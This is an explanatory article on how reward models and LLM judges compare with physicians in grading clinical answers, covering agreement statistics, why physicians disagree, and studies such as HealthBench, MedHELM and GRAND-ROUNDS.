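# Automated graders and expert graders on real clinical questions: where they disagree, why, and what would bring them together

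## How experts and machines grade clinical answers

Patients and clinicians now consult large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text, about symptoms, drugs and treatment. Grading a clinical answer means scoring an LLM's reply to a medical question. The standard of comparison is expert grading, in which physicians or other qualified clinicians read and score each answer. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an automated grader, meaning any model that scores answers in place of a person.

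The two main kinds of automated graders are reward models and LLM judges. Developers train a reward model on human scores or preferences to give each answer a number. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt, and sometimes also train further, to grade answers in words or points. Developers use both kinds to compare systems, filter answers and guide the training of new models. Automated grades can differ from experts' grades, even when experts supplied the training scores or wrote the scoring criteria, and the size of the difference depends a good deal on how it is measured.

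### Why free text needs a grader

An answer key is enough to grade a multiple-choice exam, which is one reason exam scores dominated early claims about medical AI. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tested Google's Flan-PaLM model on both exams and free text. It scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 points above the previous best. Clinicians then read its free-text answers to consumer health questions and judged only 61.9% of them to be in line with scientific consensus. The team pointed out that exam questions are easier because experts compile the case descriptions and select them to have a generally preferred answer, which many medical decisions lack.

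Older automatic measures are poorly suited to grading clinical answers. BLEU, which came from machine translation, and ROUGE, which came from summarization, score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. "Do not stop the medication" shares most of its words with "stop the medication" but gives the opposite advice. Good reference texts are also scarce. Singhal and colleagues chose not to use the ones in their datasets because automated tools or non-clinicians such as librarians had produced many of them.

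That leaves reading, which takes time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from the hospital records of 100 patients.

### How experts grade

The simplest expert grade is correct or incorrect. It suits questions with a settled answer, but it can't show that an answer is accurate yet omits an important warning. Rating scales allow grades in between. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found that evaluators mostly used Likert scales (numbered steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for example), comparison with a reference label, or a yes-or-no check for a particular fault. The review grouped the qualities that evaluators rated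 into 17 dimensions, including accuracy, currency, empathy and harm.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a point value. For a question about chest pain, an answer might gain five points for advising a call for an ambulance and lose three for giving the wrong aspirin dose. The person who writes the rubric makes the clinical judgments, and the grader only decides whether each criterion applies.

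In a head-to-head comparison, an expert picks the better of two answers to the same question. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of graders for medical models that handle images as well as text, uses such choices from three general practitioners with four to five years of experience. They compared answers on six dimensions, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity, and a majority vote settled the uncertain cases. Experts can give preferences quickly, but the preferred answer may still be dangerous, because it only has to be better than the other one.

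The best-known physician rating scheme is the one that Singhal and colleagues built for Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM that they adapted to medicine with 65 examples from clinicians. It asks the rater, among other things:

- whether the answer agrees with the scientific consensus, opposes it, or concerns a matter on which no consensus exists;
- whether it contains anything it should not;
- whether it omits anything it should contain, and whether the omission is of great or little clinical importance;
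- how severe the harm could be if somebody acted on it, on a scale from none to death, and how likely that harm is;
- whether any of it is inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular group of patients.

The team wrote these questions using focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Three clinicians then each rated the same trial answers, 25 from each dataset, and the team revised the instructions until their ratings converged. In the main study, nine clinicians graded answers to 140 consumer questions without knowing whether Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM or another clinician had written each answer.

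Med-PaLM came close to the clinicians on consensus (92.6% of answers against 92.9%) and on potential harm (5.9% against 5.7%). It omitted important information in 15.3% of its answers, compared with 47.6% for Flan-PaLM, but the share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, against 1.4% for the clinicians. Separate questions revealed these opposite changes, which a single overall mark would have hidden. Longer answers may explain both, since they leave out less but offer more room for error.

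The scheme's designers acknowledged its limits. Only one clinician graded each answer, so the main results cannot show how often two would have agreed. Nobody had validated the harm scale for written answers. It came from incident reporting in actual care, where physicians already vary widely in how severe they judge a harm to be.

### The turn to language models as graders

The use of LLM judges in healthcare research has grown quickly since September 2024, when Tam and colleagues called proposals to let LLMs evaluate LLM output "problematic" and expected human assessment to remain the gold standard in the near future. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases and found 134 studies that used an LLM judge on a healthcare task. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from January and February 2026 alone. The most common judge was GPT-4o, an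 OpenAI model from 2024, so much of the published evidence concerns models well behind the best current ones.

Automated grading has spread quickly because it saves time. In one comparison that Genovese and colleagues report, an LLM judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records, and a physician took about ten minutes.

### Reward models

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each token. To turn it into a grader, a developer adds a small layer, usually called a head, that converts the hidden state at the final token into one number. The input is the question and answer together, and the number is their score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design, and it covers both training methods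 that matter here.

One method uses answers that somebody has marked right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the model's score into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Suppose a physician has marked an answer correct. The loss is 0.11 if the model gives the answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights over thousands of examples to reduce the average loss. The textbook calls the trained model an outcome reward model. Some versions make a prediction at every token, and others average the token scores into one prediction for the whole answer. In both, the label describes only the outcome, so a physician's 0 indicates that an answer is bad but not which sentence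 made it bad.

The other method uses preferences. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the preferred answer has score a and the rejected one score b, the model's probability for the choice that the expert made is σ(a − b), and the loss is

loss = −log σ(a − b)

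If the preferred answer leads by two points, the corresponding probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected answer leads by two points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Bradley-Terry scores can therefore rank answers, but they have no built-in pass mark. A developer who wants to release only acceptable answers has to find a cut-off another way, such as by using a set of answers that experts have marked as acceptable or not. A score from cross-entropy training can be read as a probability, though that probability may be inaccurate on new material.

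People enter a reward model through its labels, and they need not be physicians. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes in its account of the standard recipe that preference labels usually come from human annotators, from a carefully prompted LLM, or from both. Even where experts do the labeling, their share can be small. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on clinical guidelines, six medical experts scored 500 questions from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The researchers trained a reward model with five heads, one per criterion, on those scores and let it rate the remaining 15,500. The experts had thus graded about 3% of the material. (The items were exam questions and not free-text answers, but the division of labor is the same.)

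### LLM judges

An LLM judge does not need a new output layer for grading. A developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer under review, the criteria and the verdict's format, such as a score from 1 to 5 with a reason. The prompt may also include a reference answer, passages from a guideline, some graded examples, or an instruction to reason step by step before scoring. The model generates its verdict as text, and a script extracts the grade. Of the 134 studies in the review by Li and colleagues, 132 relied on this kind of prompting.

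G-Eval, a refinement that Genovese and colleagues cover, has the model first write out how to apply each criterion and then fill in a form. It also weights each possible grade by the probability the model gives it, so a 60% chance of "4" and a 40% chance of "5" produce a final score of 4.4. Other developers use a panel of several different models and average their scores or take a vote.

*MedUPS* (2026), a project on uncommon medical cases, turns a judge's verdict into one number. The judge, DeepSeek-Chat, compares each answer with what happened next in the case and scores it 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria: correct, specific, grounded in the case details, and complete. The scores are weighted 3, 1, 2 and 1 and added up, and the total is divided by the maximum of 14 to give the reward used in training. A wrong answer that is fully specific and fully grounded still earns at least 6 points,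 for a reward of at least 0.43. Clinicians would have to judge whether that is too generous. The researchers fixed the weights in advance and did not test how much the results depend on them.

People give a prompted judge its criteria, weights and any examples, and do any later checking. Their choices can greatly affect its scores. Genovese and colleagues describe a team that developed a GPT-4o judge on 94 sets of medical questions and answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's scores differed from the clinician's by an average of 1.20 with the initial prompt, 0.94 once the prompt included examples annotated by experts, and 0.62 once it included detailed scoring guidelines. The exact figures deserve little weight because the set was small and the comparison scores came from a single reviewer.

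To build a fine-tuned judge, the developer collects answers that experts have graded and trains a language model to produce the same verdicts. The experts' grades then shape the model's weights and not only its instructions. Unlike a reward model, the judge still outputs text. Ten of the 134 studies did this. Five trained a smaller judge to imitate a larger one, a procedure known as distillation, in which the labels come from another machine and experts influence them only indirectly, if at all. Li and colleagues observe that fine-tuned judges agree somewhat less with the strongest models but cost less, give reproducible results and can run on a hospital's own computers, so that patient data never leaves the building.

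### How to measure agreement

The plainest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which the machine and the expert give the same grade. Its weakness is that two graders who know nothing will still agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if nearly all answers deserve the same grade. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned grades at random in their own overall proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement at chance level.

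Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe two obstetricians who classified 20 fetal heart tracings as normal or abnormal. They agreed on 17, so the observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.85. One called 30% of the tracings abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues find κ easier to interpret in terms of disagreement: the two doctors disagreed 0.31 times as often as chance would predict. They also recommend reporting agreement on each category separately, because when abnormal results are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects agreement on the normal ones.

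Correcting for chance can make agreement look much lower. One study in the review by Li and colleagues reported a raw agreement of 0.80 between judge and experts but a κ of only 0.59. Across the minority of studies that published comparable figures, raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 (13 studies, median 0.83) and κ from 0.59 to 0.88 (10 studies, median 0.78). The highest raw agreement comes from *MedGUIDE*, where annotators reviewed ratings that a panel of LLM judges had already given to exam questions. That is probably an easier test than grading free-text answers from scratch.

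When grades are scores rather than categories, researchers often report a rank correlation, which measures whether two graders put answers in the same order. Spearman's ρ replaces the scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's τ takes the number of answer pairs that both graders order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. A variant, τ-b, adjusts for ties. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports both correlations but relies mainly on preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs for which the judge picks the same winner as the reference. None of these measures shows whether one grader is more lenient than the other. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than the physician does has a perfect rank correlation with the physician, even though their scores never match.

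Each of these measures applies at two levels. The answer-level gap is the disagreement between machine and expert about individual answers. The system-level gap is their disagreement about a system's average score, or about which of several systems is better. A hospital that wants to stop bad answers from reaching patients needs a small answer-level gap. A buyer choosing between two products can tolerate many wrong grades as long as the averages are right.

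Good results at the system level are easier to get than they look. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on search engine evaluation, points out that a large and varied set of systems inflates the rank correlation, because any judge can tell the very good from the very bad and the doubtful cases are the close ones at the top. Judges also vary widely in how closely they match human rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five LLM judges each decided about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine general-purpose systems. Kendall's τ between their rankings and one from human votes ranged from 0.167 to 0.889. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so the best judges reversed the human order of two pairs and the worst reversed 15. A majority vote of all five did no better than the best single judges.

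### A worked example

Suppose a system has answered 1,000 clinical questions, 80% of them correctly. (Treating each answer as simply correct or incorrect is a simplification, since physicians often disagree.) An automated grader passes 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Incorrect | 80 | 120 | 200 |
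| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The grader passes 800 of the 1,000 answers, so it reports an accuracy of 80%, which is correct, and the system-level gap is zero. But it passes 80 wrong answers and fails 80 correct ones, and these 160 errors cancel out in the average. Raw agreement is 84%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. One in ten of the answers it passes is wrong, and two in five of the answers it fails are correct.

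The exact match is also a coincidence. With the same error rates, the grader would report 70% for a system that is right 60% of the time and 85% for one that is right 90% of the time. It raises the scores of weak systems and lowers those of strong ones, so a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 15. The ranking stays correct only because the grader makes the same kinds of error on every system. If a second system is right 78% of the time but writes its wrong answers so fluently that 60% of them pass, the grader reports 83.4% for it and wrongly ranks it above the first system. This mistake can't be seen from the two averages alone, but a sample of expert grades for each system could reveal it and correct the averages.

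## How far physicians agree with one another

Physicians' grades are a good standard of comparison only if different physicians would give much the same grades. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at 14 studies with expert graders and found that only four reported inter-rater agreement, which is how often two experts give the same answer the same grade. The published figures vary with the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) report agreement between physicians ranging from 67% to 95%.

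### Whole answers and single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they grade an answer one sentence at a time. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online health service, and paired each with three answers, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians graded the 300 answers, with three grading each one. They rated whether the answer was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks and contraindications. In some batches they rated the whole answer, and in others up to six highlighted sentences from it.

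The team measured agreement with Randolph's κ, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible grades, however often the graders use each grade. The sentence-by-sentence results are ranges because the team scored them in two ways, once with each sentence's rating kept separate and once with the ratings combined into one yes-or-no verdict per answer.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
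|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

A physician can often check a factual claim by reading one sentence, but judging relevance requires reading the whole answer. To notice a missing warning, the physician has to think of what the answer should have contained. Agreement on risks was poor in both formats, which is worrying because an answer that omits a warning can harm a patient even when every sentence in it is true.

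The high agreement figures for correctness should be read with some caution. In the sentence-by-sentence format, the three sources' average correctness scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, which left little room for disagreement. Two graders who each passed a random 97% of answers would agree on 94% of them, giving a Randolph's κ of 0.88 but a Cohen's κ of 0.

The format also changed which source scored best. When graders read answers whole, physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness and GPT-4's scored 0.92. When they graded sentence by sentence, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders had credited the models' answers for being longer. Grading six sentences took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for a whole answer. Grading three sentences took about as long as grading a whole answer, and the ratings still correlated above 0.8 with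 those from six.

### Yes-or-no questions in place of scales

Physicians can disagree when using rating scales because one physician's "partially agree" may be another's "neutral". *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google project that split broad rating-scale items into many narrow yes-or-no questions, called Precise Boolean rubrics. For example, a grader might say whether an answer mentions the patient's blood sugar instead of rating how well it uses the patient's data.

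The team tested these rubrics on questions about metabolic health, including diabetes, heart disease and obesity. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. Reliability was significantly higher with the rubrics than with rating scales.

The full rubric had so many questions that it was too slow for people to complete. An adaptive version keeps only the questions relevant to the case. It preserved the gain in reliability, cut grading time by more than half and was faster than the rating scales. Three medical experts chose the relevant questions in one version, and Google's Gemini model chose them in another. Gemini classified relevance correctly only 77% of the time, but reliability did not fall.

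Graders can agree on scores that don't reflect an answer's quality, so the team also tested whether the scores did. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, it generated answers with and without the person's own health data. An automated grader using the yes-or-no questions consistently scored the answers without the data lower, but its rating-scale scores barely differed between the two. This is good evidence that the yes-or-no questions detect missing personal detail. It doesn't establish that they detect wrong medical advice equally well, which depends on whether the people who write the questions think to ask about the error.

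### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench, a collection of health conversations from OpenAI, includes grades from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. For each verdict, a physician judged whether an answer met one written criterion. Nearly every case had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

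Physicians who are consistently strict or lenient explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the particular case. That figure overstates disagreement because their model had no separate term for answer quality, so the figure also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

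Physicians may also disagree because of slips, such as misreading an answer or judging it differently on another day. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring self-agreement alongside inter-rater agreement to separate these slips from real differences of opinion. When Bologna and colleagues had their physicians grade six answers a second time, the physicians repeated their whole-answer ratings 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% for communication of risks. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions, but physicians who rate the same answer inconsistently are unlikely to agree with each other. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement there comes from slips.

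**Vague criteria.** In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had clinicians judge whether each AI answer handled the gap appropriately, for instance by asking a question or expressing uncertainty. Two independent clinicians credited 52% and 70% of the same 50 answers, so they disagreed on at least nine. Some items were poor tests because the shortened message was still answerable or concerned an administrative task. But on the 28 answers that Afrasyab, also a physician, considered fair tests, the rates were 46% and 68%, so the gap was no smaller. The clinicians apparently differed on how much caution was enough. In HealthBench as a whole, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording alone would probably not remove most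 of the disagreement.

A physician who doesn't know a patient's age, pregnancy status or other medicines has to make assumptions, and two physicians may make different ones. HealthBench physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases without uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). This is the clearest cause that Borgohain and Mariathas found, and test designers can address it, but the uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation.

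**Specialty.** Physicians may be less willing to state a preference on questions outside their field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism, and one of them, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of 41 scenarios "comparable", mostly outside gastroenterology. Agreement was much higher on the other 19, where this physician expressed a preference. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians graded only questions from their own specialties.

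Physicians in different places may grade the same answer differently, because the right antibiotic can depend on which bacteria are resistant in a region, and the right referral on which services exist there. There is little evidence on how much this affects grades. Buckley and colleagues point out that geography and the choice between community and academic physicians could change a panel's results, and suggest having local physicians grade a small part of a national benchmark.

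In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases with genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. A larger gap would be expected, because competent physicians can reasonably differ on ambiguous questions. The grading task may explain why the rates are so close, since two physicians can agree that an answer presents both treatment options while disagreeing about which treatment is better. That disagreement is harder to set aside when physicians give an overall grade.

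### The limit on measured agreement

Suppose every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable. Two physicians each reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one physician's mistake on an answer doesn't make the other's more likely. Both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They therefore agree on 82% of answers. For any two graders with accuracies a and b, the formula is

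agreement = a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b)

A perfect grader has a = 1, so its agreement with a physician equals the physician's accuracy, 90%. The other 10% are the physician's mistakes, so a grader could score above 90% only by making some of the same mistakes.

Adding physicians raises the limit. If each physician is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. This is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.9³ = 72.9%) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%).

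| Grader | Agreement with one physician | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another physician, 90% accurate | 82% | 87.8% |
| Perfect grader | 90% | 97.2% |

The formula can also estimate accuracy from agreement. If the HealthBench physicians met these assumptions, their 77.5% agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with any one of them on about 87% of cases.

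κ varies even when accuracy does not. If half of the answers are acceptable, the two 90%-accurate physicians have a κ of 0.64. If 80% are acceptable, chance agreement rises and κ falls to 0.53, though the physicians are exactly as good as before. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports a real case in which two experts agreed on 75% of simple questions about patient records but had a κ of only 0.34, because 72.5% of the answers were "False". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends publishing confidence intervals and an analysis of where the disagreements fall, which a lone κ does not provide.

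A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with one another, although machine-learning researchers often treat inter-rater agreement as the highest score a model can reach. The table shows why, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) confirmed it with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They simulated two noisy annotators, trained a simple model on labels from both, and compared all three on new items. The annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35, because it had learned the pattern behind the labels and applied it without the annotators' random variation. The model's advantage grew when one annotator was more lenient than the other, because the model learned a threshold between theirs. The advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the model lacked information the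 annotators used.

### Why matching physicians' agreement is not enough

Researchers often compare a machine's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. Bologna and colleagues found that, on correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with their experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of LLM judges came closer to the original expert panel's scores than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. Under the assumptions above, such graders would be as good as physicians, since a grader that agrees with a 90%-accurate physician 82% of the time must itself be 90% accurate. But those assumptions treat every answer as equally difficult.

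Suppose instead that 500 of 1,000 answers are clear and 500 are borderline. Physicians always grade the clear ones correctly. On each borderline one, a physician independently has a 70% chance of giving the majority verdict, so two physicians agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the borderline answers. Overall, they agree on 500 + 290 = 790 answers, or 79%. An automated grader that always gives the majority verdict on borderline answers would agree with any one physician on 350 of them, 60 more than another physician would. It could therefore get 60 of the clear answers wrong and still agree with a physician 79% of the time. No physician would make those 60 mistakes, which might include passing a dangerous drug dose.

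*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled and compared the majority label with the readings of three other radiologists. The three matched it 95% of the time when the first five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time when those five had split three to two. For support devices such as tubes, the radiologists' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed findings and false alarms, fell from 0.98 on unanimous images to 0.72 on the most disputed ones. Four AI models scored about 0.76 on both, far below the radiologists on the unanimous images and slightly above them on the most disputed ones. A pooled average would have hidden much of this difference.

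Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agree. For clinical answers, this means first checking an automated grader on the answers physicians find easy to grade. This requires several expert grades per answer, because a single grade doesn't show whether other experts would dispute it.

### Shared errors and questions without a single truth

Physicians learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the two physicians are still 90% accurate, but half of their errors fall on answers that every colleague would also misjudge. They now agree 90.5% of the time. A perfect grader still agrees with either of them only 90% of the time, so it looks slightly worse than a physician. The majority of three is right 94.2% of the time instead of 97.2%, and adding more physicians can't correct the 5% of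 answers they all misjudge. Detecting those errors requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a current guideline or the patient's outcome.

Statistical tests for replacing human graders face the same difficulty. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that needs only a modest set of examples, all labeled by the same people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the test to data in which different people graded different items. It repeatedly draws panels of human grades, swaps one human grade for the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the panel is no worse than before, within a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. This is a stricter check than comparing two averages by eye, but an LLM will pass more easily if it misses the same things the panel misses.

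The derivation also assumes that each answer has one true grade. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) questions treating all variation between human labels as noise. If two treatments are both acceptable, two physicians who prefer different ones can disagree without either being wrong, and "90% accurate" has no clear meaning. A third expert can settle the dispute, but the resulting label is not necessarily the truth. Elangovan and colleagues would count it as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently.

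When raters must pick a single grade for an ambiguous item, people and LLM judges may choose differently even if both would accept the same set of grades. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that this affects which automated grader a developer would choose, because judges that rank among the best on forced single choices can rank among the worst when the comparison allows several correct grades. For disputed clinical questions, researchers could therefore ask physicians to mark every grade they consider defensible, and count an automated grader as wrong only when its grade falls outside that set.

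## Agreement studies on written cases with fixed rubrics

A direct way to compare an automated grader with physicians is to have both grade the same answers using the same written criteria. Researchers have done this with published case reports, exam questions, clinical notes and emergency-department records. Since the material and criteria are the same, differences in grades come from how the graders apply the criteria.

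Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, and a grader decides separately for each criterion whether an answer meets it. The physicians disagreed with one another often enough that even a perfect grader would contradict some of them.

A rubric also determines what counts as a good answer. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) observe that exhaustive, risk-averse answers do well under HealthBench's rubrics. They think this suits a chatbot that advises patients on its own better than an assistant that works alongside a clinician. A grader could apply such a rubric exactly as intended and still favor answers that a busy clinician would find too long.

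### MedHELM's jury

MedHELM is a collection of 35 benchmarks for everyday medical work, such as writing notes and answering patients' questions. Thirteen require free-text responses, which a jury of three LLMs grades with a rubric tailored to each benchmark. To check the jury's grades, clinicians independently scored 56 of the same outputs, 31 from ACI-Bench (clinical notes) and 25 from MEDIQA-QA (answers to health questions).

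Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, after rescaling each grader's scores to the same average and spread. They made the same comparison for ROUGE-L and for BERTScore, which numerically compares the meanings of words in an answer and a reference text.

| | Jury | Clinicians with one another | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
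| ACI-Bench | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| MEDIQA-QA | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The data are too limited to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which includes every other figure in the top row. The jury came first only when the two sets were combined. On clinical notes it did worse than simple word overlap, and on health questions it did slightly worse than BERTScore. The clinicians' 0.43 is also low, so matching it is not a demanding test.

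Grading with the jury also cost between $766 and $960 for each system tested. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, producing all the answers cost $43 and grading the free-text ones cost $772.

### Eight judges on five tasks

Buckley and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Their benchmark, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave in seven studies. The physicians were grading 5,250 responses by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Five of the benchmark's six tasks served to test automated graders:

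- **NEJM conferences:** difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The response is a list of possible diagnoses, which graders score 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 on the Bond scale. A 5 means that the list includes the correct diagnosis.
- **Emergency cases:** real cases from a Boston hospital, also scored on the Bond scale.
- **Landmark cases:** a 19-point rubric with credit for proposing diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, reaching the right one and suggesting next steps.
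- **Management cases:** several questions about how to treat a patient, each with its own rubric. The points add up to one score per case.
- **NEJM Healer:** consultation notes, scored out of 10 for the summary of the case, the list of diagnoses and the explanations of the leading diagnosis and its alternatives.

Eight models graded the responses using the original rubrics, without training on the physicians' scores. Three were large proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5), and five were smaller open models. The table gives the best judge on each task, with κ in brackets.

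| Task | Best judge | Best judge with physicians | Physicians with one another | Lowest of the eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | Claude | 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) | 46% |
| Emergency cases | Claude | 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) | 75% |
| Landmark cases | Gemini | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) | 28% |
| NEJM conferences | GPT-5 | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) | 53% |
| Management cases | Claude | 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) | 17% |

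The best judge for each task reached the physicians' level of agreement on three of the five tasks and was below it on the other two. But each best judge was chosen after the results were known. Claude was the best judge on three tasks and the worst of the eight judges on the Landmark cases.

A model's size was a poor guide to how well it graded. Two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, tied with GPT-5 at 87% on the NEJM conferences, and all five open models beat both GPT-5 and Claude on the Landmark cases. A hospital that chose a judge by its general reputation could therefore end up with a worse one.

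Buckley and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with physicians somewhat differently from physicians' agreement with each other. They compared two physicians' separate scores with each other, but compared the judge with a reconciled or average score wherever several physicians had graded a response. Combined scores contain fewer random errors, which slightly favors the judge. The team also replaced each missing grade with the value farthest from the physicians' score, which worked against the judge.

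Two of the tasks also use very few cases. The 185 Landmark responses cover four cases, and the 258 management responses cover three. The confidence intervals treat every response as independent, so they understate how much the results might change with new cases.

### What counts as agreement

Buckley and colleagues counted a judge as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on the Bond scale, or within 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. That 10% is one point on the Healer scale and 1.9 points on the Landmark scale. On the management cases they applied the tolerance to the total score for the case, so a judge could be too generous on one question and too strict on another and still count as agreeing.

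Some tolerance is reasonable, because few clinicians would care about the difference between 14 and 15 points out of 19. But it makes agreement easier to reach on some scales than on others. Two graders picking whole-number scores at random, with every score equally likely, would agree 44% of the time on the Bond scale, 26% on the Healer scale and about 15% on the Landmark scale.

Scores cluster near the top of the Bond scale, which makes agreement even easier to reach. On the NEJM conferences, physicians' scores averaged 88% of the maximum. A judge that gave every response a 4 without reading it would agree with every physician score of 3, 4 or 5.

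The κ values in the table use a version called quadratic-weighted κ. Ordinary κ treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 0 against a 5. The quadratic version squares the distance between the two scores:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the graders) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

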